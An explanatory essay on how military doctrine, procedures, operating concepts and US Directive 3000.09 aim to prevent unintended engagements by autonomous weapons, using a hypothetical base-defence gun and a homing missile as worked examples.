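# Doctrine, Procedures and Operating Concepts as Means of Reducing Military Mistakes with AI Systems

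## Doctrine, procedures and operating concepts, and the mistakes they are meant to prevent

Military doctrine is the set of officially approved principles that guide how armed forces act. The US military classes doctrine, procedures, training and plans of operation as non-materiel means, which are changes in how a force organises, teaches and directs its people. Materiel is the force's equipment, including its software.

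Armed forces use doctrine, procedures and other non-materiel means to prevent mistakes with every sort of weapon. These means matter more for weapons that run partly on their own software, because people must make some of the decisions before the system starts and may have only seconds to correct it afterwards. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American directive on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A decision-support system gathers or ranks information or makes recommendations, for example by listing possible targets, and a person decides.

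Autonomous weapons in this sense are older than modern AI. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but switches it to automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track.

### One base and its rules

Suppose a similar gun defends an air base against drones, alongside a radar, cameras and a jammer. In the gun's first mode, the operator approves every shot. In its second mode, the gun fires at whatever its software classes as a hostile drone, and the operator can only stop it. Several kinds of rules govern this gun.

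Doctrine is the most general of the three. One principle might be that defenders engage a threat as far from the base as they can reliably identify it. This applies to any base and does not specify where the gun stands or who fires it. The Department of the Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) describes doctrine as authoritative but requiring judgment to apply, so a commander may depart from it, but only for a good reason.

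Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are more specific. The Army treats them as part of doctrine, while the Department of Defense lists them alongside doctrine. Tactics concern the arrangement of forces in relation to each other, the ground and the enemy. In this case, that means putting the gun and the jammer where they cover the likely approaches. A technique is a way of doing a task that leaves room for choice. One crew may confirm a radar contact by camera and another may send out an observer, depending on the weather.

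A procedure leaves no such room. The Department of the Army defines procedures as standard, detailed steps that soldiers complete the same way every time, such as the nine-line radio message that requests a medical evacuation. At the base, the crew might have a procedure for turning on automatic mode: read the list of friendly flights, ask the control tower whether the sector is empty, announce the change by radio, switch, and write down the time. With fixed steps, a tired crew does not have to remember what matters. But the Army warns that doing things the same way every time makes a force predictable. An attacker who learns that six contacts trigger automatic mode can send six cheap decoys to trigger it.

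A concept of operations, or CONOPS, is specific to a particular mission. Under the joint definition, reproduced in the Department of the Army's *Operational Terms*, it expresses what a commander intends to accomplish and how, using available resources. The Army's own definition adds how subordinate units cooperate and in what sequence. For the base, the CONOPS might have the jammer act first, the gun fire only at drones that get past it, and helicopters stay on the northern side. It would also name the officer who may order automatic mode. Naming that officer is a matter of command and control, the exercise of authority by a designated commander over assigned forces.

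An Army concept, unlike a CONOPS, is a proposal for fighting differently, usually five to fifteen years ahead, and units in the field do not use it. Doctrine draws first on experience, often decades of it. A new AI weapon has no such record, so its first users must either borrow doctrine from older weapons or work from unproven ideas.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders stating when and how force may be used. They might allow the base to fire on an armed drone flying towards it but forbid firing on one that hovers outside the fence. Commanders turn these orders into practical instructions through control measures, such as the weapons control status. An air defence commander declares this status for a given area and time to set the conditions under which crews may engage. For example, the gun might be free to fire in the eastern sector until midnight but need permission after that.

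Doctrine, procedures and operating concepts help only if people can apply them under pressure. Training teaches the crew how the gun works, where it goes wrong and what the rules require. In a rehearsal, the unit practises what it expects to do on a given mission. A playbook collects prepared CONOPS and TTPs for recurring situations. The base's playbook might have separate pages for a single drone, a mass attack and a lost radio link, each listing who decides, who acts and what happens if something fails.

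### DOTMLPF-P, and where equipment ends

American planners have a checklist, known as DOTMLPF-P, for closing a gap in what their forces can do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3170.01I* (2015) lists its categories as doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities and policy, and distinguishes materiel from non-materiel solutions. If drones keep getting past the base's gun at night, a better sensor is a materiel solution. A second operator on the night shift falls under personnel, and a new rule on who may order automatic mode falls under doctrine or policy.

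The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM JCIDS Manual 2018* (2018) writes the acronym with a small m, as DOTmLPF-P, in the name of a document that recommends such changes. The small m stands for equipment that does not have to be developed from scratch, such as more copies of a radar already in service. According to *DOTMLPF Change Recommendation (DCR)*, a page on the defence purchasing reference site AcqNotes, such a recommendation changes existing joint resources without a new acquisition programme.

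The Department of the Army usually tries changing doctrine first because it is often the easiest and quickest item to change. But an Army manual allows one to three years for the force to fully understand a major change, and up to five for the change to reach everyone. Until then, some units follow the old rule and others the new one. This delay matters if a weapon's software changes every few months.

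Software also makes it harder to separate equipment from its use. Suppose the gun's program scores each radar contact from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a hostile drone, and the crew sets the minimum score at which the gun may fire. Lowering this threshold lets the gun hit more drones, but also more birds and friendly aircraft. The program and its threshold control are materiel. But a unit that sets the threshold to 0.9 under a written rule hasn't bought equipment or changed any code, so its choice is non-materiel under the AcqNotes description.

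But suppose that testers tried the gun only with thresholds from 0.8 to 0.95. Nobody has measured how the weapon behaves when a crew sets the threshold to 0.6, even though the hardware is the same. The Department of Defense's rules for software changes address a related problem. Under these rules, testers look for new operating states, meaning new conditions the system can be in, and may have to test the weapon's behaviour in each. By the same logic, procedure can govern the choice of a threshold within the tested range, but widening that range is a job for engineers and testers. The safest arrangement combines software that blocks values outside the range with a rule on who may change the value within it.

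### Five kinds of mistake

The main outcome US policy is meant to prevent is an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department of Defense attributes failures to many causes, including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. Sorting mistakes by what goes wrong in use, rather than by cause, makes it easier to see which measure should prevent each one.

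One obvious mistake is wrong identification, as when a gun's software classes a friendly delivery drone as hostile or an analyst's program marks an ambulance as a military truck. To prevent this, a procedure can require evidence from a second, independent source before anyone fires. For aircraft, that source can be identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft and reads its coded reply. Small drones may lack the equipment to reply, in which case the crew must rely on cameras, flight plans and a call to the control tower.

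A weapon can also identify its target correctly but strike in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The gun might follow a hostile drone across the fence and fire towards a village, or keep firing after the commander has ended the alert. US policy requires weapons to complete engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator for further input. Engineers can build in such limits, but they cannot know where the village is or when the alert ends. That information has to come from the CONOPS and from control measures such as the weapon engagement zone, the airspace in which a particular weapon is normally responsible for dealing with threats.

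Use beyond tested conditions is harder to notice, because the weapon may seem to work. A gun tested in a desert may misidentify contacts over the sea, and an enemy may begin flying drones of a shape absent from the software's training data. To prevent such mistakes, doctrine and training state the weapon's limits, and orders require operators to stay within them. The Department of Defense directs its senior field commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and operator training. These limits do little good unless somebody also watches for changes in conditions after the weapon enters service, and plans for this monitoring are not always clear. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, of ten officials who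 each worked on a military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

A failure to intervene occurs when a person could have stopped a weapon's error but did not. An operator-supervised weapon, such as the base's gun, is supposed to let its operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator needs materiel to do this, namely clear status displays and a stop control, but also needs drills, a manageable workload and permission to stop the gun without asking first. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, objects to the phrase human "in the loop" because it falsely implies constant oversight of every weapon. He points out that nobody can overrule some missiles after launch. People have to exercise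 their judgment before firing those missiles, because they cannot intervene afterward to correct a poor decision.

Finally, friendly systems can harm one another even when each works as designed. The jammer may cut the link to the base's own drones, or the gun may fire into airspace that a neighbouring unit's aircraft are crossing. No single crew can see the whole problem, so whoever controls the shared space is responsible for the preventive measures. An air corridor is a route that keeps friendly aircraft from being fired on by their own side, provided every gun crew respects it. A restricted operations zone reserves airspace for a specific activity. Most Army doctrine leaves room for judgment, but the Department of the Army requires soldiers to follow without deviation any control measures that prevent fratricide, the killing of friendly forces.

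One event can fall under several of these headings. If the gun shoots down a returning friendly drone, the software misidentified it, but the planners may also have failed to update the corridor, and the operator may have been slow to press stop. This is a reason to have several measures, as long as they do not all depend on the same information. If the identification procedure and the corridor both rely on one flight list, a single wrong entry makes both fail.

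The opposite mistake is failing to fire at a real attacker. The Department of Defense states that reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels does not mean never engaging targets. Recent American guidance on drones gives more weight to the risk of not firing. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". An extra check before firing may save a friendly aircraft, but it may also let an attacking drone through, so whoever writes the procedure has to weigh both risks.

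### Automation bias

Many of these measures rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Automation bias, which is over-reliance on an automated system even against contrary evidence, weakens that safeguard.

Psychologists who have studied the bias in controlled experiments distinguish two errors. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. At the base, for example, the operator does nothing about a drone that is plainly visible on camera because the radar program has not flagged it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the program labels a returning friendly drone as hostile, and the operator approves the shot even though the tower has just announced the drone's arrival. In automatic mode the gun fires without approval, and the same misplaced trust leads the operator not to stop a wrong engagement.

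Errors of omission and commission call for different remedies. Procedures can guard against omission by requiring a crew to search the camera picture at set intervals, whether or not an alarm has sounded. They can also require the crew to look for evidence that contradicts the machine, which guards against commission, as does practice in sessions where the machine is sometimes wrong. Only telling operators to be suspicious could cause new errors, since a crew that distrusts a good system will override correct warnings.

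### The homing missile

In most of these cases a procedure backs up a machine, but American policy also includes a case where the procedure supplies something the machine lacks entirely.

The Department of Defense directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a missile that locks on after launch, the operator selects one enemy warship, and the missile flies towards the ship's expected position with its seeker (the sensor in its nose) switched off. Near that position, the seeker turns on and searches the area in its view (the "acquisition basket"), and the missile homes in on a ship found there without further human approval. If a second ship is in view, a simple seeker cannot distinguish it from the one the operator selected.

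The Department classes the missile as semi-autonomous if it relies on TTPs to maximise the probability that the selected target is the only one in the basket when the seeker activates, even though the missile looks autonomous when judged by that final step alone. Such TTPs might set a maximum age for the last report of the ship's position, require a check for other vessels nearby, and fix the point at which the seeker switches on.

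Limiting the delay between the last report of a ship's position and the activation of a missile's seeker reduces the risk that the seeker will find another ship. As a rough calculation, a ship moving at 30 knots covers 5 nautical miles in ten minutes, so ten minutes after the report it could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles. If the seeker must search the whole circle and other ships are scattered at random, on average one per 1,000 square nautical miles, the chance that at least one of them is in the circle is 1 − e<sup>−0.079</sup>, or about 7.5 percent. After twenty minutes the circle is four times as large and the chance is about 27 percent. In this example, a rule that cuts the delay from twenty minutes to ten reduces the risk by more than two thirds without any change to the missile.

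Whether a weapon is classified as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what the operator selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific target group, but a general type of target, such as one model of tank, does not. A missile launched to find any ship of a certain class would therefore be classified as autonomous, even if its hardware were identical to that of a missile launched at a particular flotilla. The classification matters because some autonomous weapons need additional approval by senior officials that purely semi-autonomous weapons do not.

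Better seekers may make the boundary harder to draw. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognise its target after launch, and sees the same human judgment in it as in today's radar-guided missiles, because a commander still authorises force, an operator still fires, and only the seeker differs. The definitions are still in dispute, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for an update to them. A better seeker might eventually tell the chosen ship from its neighbour and take over part of the procedure's work. Until then, the safeguard depends on the crew's discipline and its knowledge of which ships are in the area, and the directive sets no figure for the probability that the TTPs are supposed to maximise. A crew that fires on an old report breaks the Department's rule to use weapons consistently with their TTPs, but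 the rule does not physically prevent the launch.

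## What military rules require before an autonomous weapon is used

The duty to use a weapon in line with its procedures comes from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons. The directive binds everyone in the Department, but it is not a law, and the Department can rewrite it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012. The latest public version dates from January 2023.

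The directive's main standard requires designers to build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Department does not set one level for every weapon. Horowitz notes that no American rule requires a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite one. For the base's gun, that judgment may be an officer's decision to allow automatic mode over an empty sector for ten minutes. The quality of the decision depends on what the officer has learned about the gun and on the procedure for checking that the sector is empty.

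### Duties from design to use

The Department of Defense requires realistic testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, along with training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) "applicable to the system in question". A general air defence manual would therefore not be enough for a new gun. Together, the testing, training, doctrine and TTPs must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, keep its engagements within the intended time and area, and be robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences.

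Most of this work falls on the military departments, such as the Army and the Navy, and on other bodies that develop weapons, such as Special Operations Command. They must produce a weapon's employment concepts, doctrine, TTPs and training as part of its design and development. They must also certify that operators are trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and TTPs, so that those operators can exercise judgment and follow the rules of engagement. An operator who can start the gun but does not know when the rules allow automatic mode should not be certified. However, the directive does not set a number of training hours, a pass mark or an expiry date for certificates.

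The same organisations must periodically review training, TTPs and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The Department does not define "periodically", so an annual review could lag behind a gun whose software changes every few months. The organisation that owns a weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. This partly fills the gap, but the new results help a crew only if somebody turns them into new instructions.

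The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, has to develop joint doctrine, tactics, techniques, procedures and training for these weapons. This matters because one service's procedures do not bind another. If the Army owns the base's gun and the Navy owns the helicopters, the pilots may not know the Army's procedure for switching the gun to automatic mode. The Chairman's doctrine must also cover combined operations, in which allied forces take part.

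Once a weapon is in the field, the duties pass to the combatant commanders, who direct American forces in a region or for a particular function. They must use it in line with its doctrine, TTPs, testing and approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A commander who is short of certified operators cannot let an untrained person operate the weapon. Everyone who authorises, directs or operates it must also take appropriate care and obey the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

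Some autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs conduct the first before formal development. They verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and its concept of employment together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A procedure can therefore make up for a weakness in the equipment. For example, reviewers might accept a gun that sometimes confuses drones with light aircraft if the concept of employment restricts it to closed airspace.

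Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research official as a reviewer. The reviewers must now verify that the weapon, its controls, doctrine, TTPs and training have been shown to allow people to exercise appropriate judgment, so having a manual is not enough. They must also verify that adequate training, TTPs and doctrine are available, periodically reviewed, and used by operators and commanders to understand the weapon's limits. There must also be a plan for monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use.

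### Weapons that skip the senior review

The Department of Defense exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets. For bases and crewed vehicles, this exemption covers defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle in the ordinary way. Finally, the Department exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel. The table applies these rules to some examples.

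| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The base's gun, supervised by an operator, against a mass drone attack | No | It defends a staffed installation against materiel targets |
| The same gun in automatic mode, against people crossing the fence | Yes | People are not materiel targets |
| A homing missile fired at one selected warship | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A missile launched to find any ship of a certain class | Yes | It is autonomous and has no exempt defensive role |
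| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed patrol boat from drones | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vessel against materiel targets |
| A jammer that selects and disrupts drones by itself | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| A separate program that recommends targets to an analyst | No | The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons |

The exemptions depend on how the Department intends to use a weapon, so the same hardware can be exempt for one use but not another. Combatant commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its permitted uses. A CONOPS that reserves the gun's automatic mode for mass drone attacks therefore has a legal purpose as well as a practical one, because it keeps the gun within its exemption.

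An exempt weapon still needs training, doctrine, TTPs and certified operators, but it does not need three senior officials to check that these are adequate. The ordinary purchasing process has to catch any weakness, and the Department requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt. The service that wants a supervised defensive weapon, the type with the longest record of use, is therefore left with much of the responsibility for it.

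A weapon that has already passed also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. Moving a gun from desert bases to harbours could count as a substantial difference. The directive does not define the term, but a working group of officials from across the Department can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that laboratory work and early field experiments do not need the review, according to Breaking Defense.

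The exclusion of software that only recommends targets is harder to defend. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. It argues that the decisive choices may now happen in this software, before any drone or missile is involved. Under the present definitions, a missile's seeker could go through years of review while the program that chose the missile's target went through none. Widening the definition would close that gap, but it would send many more programs to the same few reviewers.

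The directive also allows the senior review to be waived in cases of urgent military need. The under secretaries involved or the Vice Chairman may request a waiver from the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who can waive either of the two reviews or both. The waiver clause covers only the rules on senior review, so the services still have to write TTPs and certify operators. But a service is most likely to rush that work when the need is urgent, and a waiver removes the outside officials who would have noticed. Congress has since enacted a provision on the notification of such waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

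### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by mid-November, so the public can still hold it only to the 2023 version. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the new text, since it changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it.

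Trump's instructions do not make clear how a new text would affect training and procedures. He told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced AI models widely available without delay. But he also required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, called for rigorous testing, and held commanders responsible at every level. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The base's gun in automatic mode could meet that definition if its operator has the time and skill to correct it.

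Trump separately gave officials 120 days to create an AI curriculum for national security staff that covers what AI systems can and cannot do. This would support the training that the directive requires, although a general course cannot teach the faults of a particular weapon. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. This makes the rules that commanders write for themselves more important.

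A week after the order, before anyone had a draft to judge, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths if it weakened safeguards. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, and that the ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when the error began with a recommendation from a decision-support system.

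Congress may set some of the rules itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft of the annual defence act that would set rules for autonomous weapons. One section would require the Pentagon to assess whether using AI erodes essential skills among service members. This matters for every procedure that relies on an operator to take over from a machine, because an operator who never identifies aircraft unaided may no longer be able to do so when the software fails. The House draft is less detailed, but it would direct the Pentagon to address many of the same issues in its update.

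The act was still a bill in mid-November, when *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported that Democrats had won both chambers and would take over the committees in January 2027. The number of weapons that need such rules is likely to grow. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous weapons.

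### The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's doctrine for joint targeting sets out how American forces decide what to fire at in combat. Bloomberg journalists read an unclassified revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not release, and their account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The newest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders have to rely on the passages Bloomberg selected.

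A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also predicts that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". The base's gun already starts engagements under human monitoring when it is in automatic mode. The change would extend that arrangement from last-second defence to choosing targets more broadly, where a person usually has more time to decide first.

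The doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It states that forces need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but NDTV reports that it does not supply them. New passages on reducing civilian harm appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but a connection between the two is unproven. The Joint Staff says the revision came from a years-long process that drew on exercises, wargames and forecasts.

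A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. But Directive 3000.09 does not contain that assurance, and it permits autonomous weapons. Because the chapter looks ahead, it is more like an Army concept than like most doctrine, and the passages Bloomberg reported contain no steps for a crew to follow when the AI acts first.

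### The counter-drone memo

Defenders against drones need permission to use radio frequencies, safety and legal reviews, and authority to connect their equipment to military networks. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up these approvals. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent reported.

One of the memo's principles closely matches the argument for non-materiel means. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, buying, testing or delivering a system does not count as success unless operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right personnel, policies, permissions and training. A working jammer, for example, would not count as a success if its crew had no authority to switch it on. An official who wants to fund a training course can cite this principle against spending the whole budget on equipment.

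The rest of the memo is meant to speed up reviews and approvals. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals so operators can start while others finish the longer-term paperwork. If an official has not answered a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

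Reusing one base's approval at another may reduce mistakes as well as delays, because a second review of identical equipment may find little, and reviewers who skip it have more time for new systems. But reusing an approval is safer for hardware than for procedures. A gun approved at a base with closed airspace may behave the same way at a base near a civilian airport, but the old flight checks would be inadequate there. It would then be critical to decide whether the new location counts as a material change.

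The memo also changes the deciding official's incentives. A refusal requires a signed explanation, which goes to the task force in charge of counter-drone work, while the published summaries mention no equivalent for an approval. An official who doubts a crew's training therefore finds it easier to approve. However, the Pentagon's announcement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo leaves existing rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise compromises to safety. Under those rules, the crew at the base would still need the same permission to fire.

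### Britain and the Political Declaration

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They cover military AI in general, while Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. The British rules therefore apply to a program that recommends targets to an analyst, even if it controls no weapon.

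The British publication turns ethical principles into duties that apply throughout a system's life. One principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs, which makes training a requirement for decision aids as well as weapons. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and more senior people decide on projects with greater ethical risk. The American directive is narrower but more specific about weapons, since it names the officials who must sign off and lists doctrine and TTPs among the things they must check.

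The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies to more countries than Directive 3000.09 but requires less of them. More than fifty states have endorsed it, including Britain. They agree that people who use or approve military AI should be trained well enough to understand its limits, make judgments that suit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Directive 3000.09 does not mention automation bias by name, but its requirements for clear displays and operator training address some of the same problem. The Declaration is not legally binding, and each state writes its own doctrine and judges its own compliance.

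### Are the duties too weak?

Critics of the American rules have pointed to a change in wording. In the 2012 version of the directive, the Department of Defense stated that testing, training, doctrine and TTPs would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. In 2023 it replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which is on its face a weaker commitment.

There is a good statistical reason for the change, whatever the Department's motive. Suppose that a gun has a 1 percent chance of an unintended engagement in each trial. The chance of no unintended engagements in 300 independent trials is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. So 300 clean trials cannot rule out an error rate of 1 percent, and they provide little evidence about conditions that the testers never tried. The newer wording is more accurate because no test programme can ensure that a weapon will work.

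"Sufficient" means little without a number. One reviewer might require evidence that fewer than one engagement in 1,000 goes wrong, another might accept one in 50, and both could truthfully sign that their confidence was sufficient. The Department of Defense has its research under secretary oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figure. It also has no equivalent figure for people, such as the share of wrong recommendations a trained crew must catch for its training to count as adequate.

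Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, makes the more basic objection that a review process cannot replace limits on the weapons themselves. If reviewers can approve any weapon once they are satisfied with its training and tests, the protection depends on their judgment and the pressure they are under. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, for instance, would apply however well a crew had learned its drills. The directive comes closest to such a limit in its exemptions for supervised defence, which cover only materiel targets, but senior reviewers may still approve a weapon outside those exemptions.

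Pentagon officials do not dispute that the rules are procedural. When the updated directive came out in 2023, Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that it prohibits no particular weapon and that the update was "not a major policy change". He said the update was meant to clarify what the policy requires. According to the Arms Control Association, the clearer review process was apparently meant to make it easier to advance autonomous weapons. Both accounts could be right, because a developer who knows what reviewers want can satisfy them faster, either by making the weapon safer or by preparing better paperwork.

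The Pentagon's fullest defence of the directive is a spokesperson's statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), which says the directive allows the Department to develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them. This answers the charge that there are no safeguards, but not Human Rights Watch's doubt that procedural safeguards are enough for some weapons. However, procedures are hard to avoid for the weapons that would remain legal under a treaty. A ban on targeting people would not stop the base's gun from mistaking a friendly helicopter for a drone. Preventing that would still require tests, trained crews and rules for the airspace.

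The same spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers have found a weapon's TTPs inadequate, or whether they have ever refused a weapon for that reason. The directive shows that the Department has imposed duties and who must carry them out, but not whether they did so, let alone whether the duties reduced mistakes. Proof of a reduction would have to come from accident records or from comparisons of crews with different training and procedures.

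In the Government Accountability Office survey of ten AI projects, four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, KJZZ reported. Those principles come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that a memo does not have the force of a department instruction. The survey therefore does not show that anybody broke Directive 3000.09. Officials also told the auditors that they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

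## How procedures are written while the hardware is being built

Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon's procedures to be written during its development, which is difficult because engineers are still changing the weapon. A service can finalise the hardware before it writes the procedures, or it can give prototypes to users who write procedures while the engineers keep working. Most programmes do some of both, but the two approaches lead to different errors.

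### The usual sequence

Suppose the Army wants a new gun to defend its bases against drones. Planners first write a requirement, a document that describes the gap (drones get through at night) and what would close it. Other officers write a concept, which describes how a base would fight with the gun. A company then builds a prototype, and an experimental unit, a small group of soldiers who test new equipment, works out how to use it.

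The unit writes draft TTPs, such as the steps for switching on automatic mode, and tests them in an exercise with real helicopters and mock attackers. The crew might need 90 seconds to read the list of friendly flights when the attackers arrive in 60. The unit would then revise the draft so that the control tower sends a short list every ten minutes. Once the steps stop changing, instructors build a course around them and the Army certifies the crews who pass. Doctrine comes last because doctrine writers want to know what has worked in many units over several years.

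With this sequence, every crew trains on the same finished gun. But a bad assumption in the requirement can survive for years. If the planners assumed that one operator could watch two guns, the company will design the display for that, and the Army may buy hundreds before an exercise reveals that operators miss warnings from the second gun. By then, changing the display costs far more than adding a sentence to the manual, so the Army will be tempted to write that operators must monitor both guns continuously, which a tired operator cannot do.

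The manual can also be out of date by the time crews receive it. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan, puts the normal minimum for revising the Pentagon's core doctrine at 15 months. If engineers updated the gun's software every two weeks, they would release about 32 versions in that time. Suppose each version had a 3 percent chance of making some step in the manual wrong, for example by moving the stop control to another screen. The chance of at least one wrong step after 32 independent updates would be 1 − 0.97<sup>32</sup>, or about 62 percent.

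### Writing while the prototypes change

In the parallel approach, soldiers receive an early prototype, write a page of instructions, follow it for two weeks and tell the engineers what went wrong. The engineers then modify the gun while the soldiers revise their instructions. If a crew keeps missing warnings from the second gun, the company can still improve the display because it has not yet built hundreds of them.

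However, crews can carry habits from one version to the next. For example, if an early version of the gun sometimes ignores the stop button, the crew may learn to press it twice. If the engineers then fix the fault and make the second press mean "resume", a crew that nobody has told will stop the gun and immediately restart it. The danger comes from using the old procedure, which was right for the prototype, with new software that is also correct.

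Procedures can also diverge if each base writes its own, and a soldier who moves between bases may then follow the wrong steps under pressure. The first users are often specialists with an engineer nearby, so steps that work for them may fail for an ordinary crew on a night shift.

Careful record-keeping reduces these risks. A unit can mark each procedure with the software version it applies to and withdraw the procedure when the version changes. It can also separate rules that should outlast any update, such as who may order automatic mode, from details such as which screen to open. Both measures are inexpensive, but someone has to be assigned to carry them out.

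The distinction between developers and users may not last. In *The Department of Defense's Roadmap to Mass Autonomy*, Campbell and McCubrey expect troops to use software and other technical means to reconfigure drones and their payloads as missions change. They propose a training task force tied to all autonomous systems development, to work out how to teach users quickly while the systems are still being developed. They also expect the Pentagon to rely heavily on manufacturers' staff to solve early problems alongside operators. This would help the first units, but a procedure is incomplete if it depends on a contractor being present.

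### JCIDS and what replaced it

From 2003 to 2025, the usual sequence began with the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. A service that found a gap in its capabilities had to consider non-materiel solutions before asking for new equipment. If equipment was necessary, the service described the gap in one document and the performance it wanted in another. A council under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviewed the most important of these documents. The service also had to describe what the equipment would require in each DOTMLPF-P category.

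JCIDS therefore made planners consider procedures early, but a service could state that the gun would need new TTPs and a training course without anyone having written either. Approval also took a long time, which suited ships and aircraft better than drones whose software changes every few weeks.

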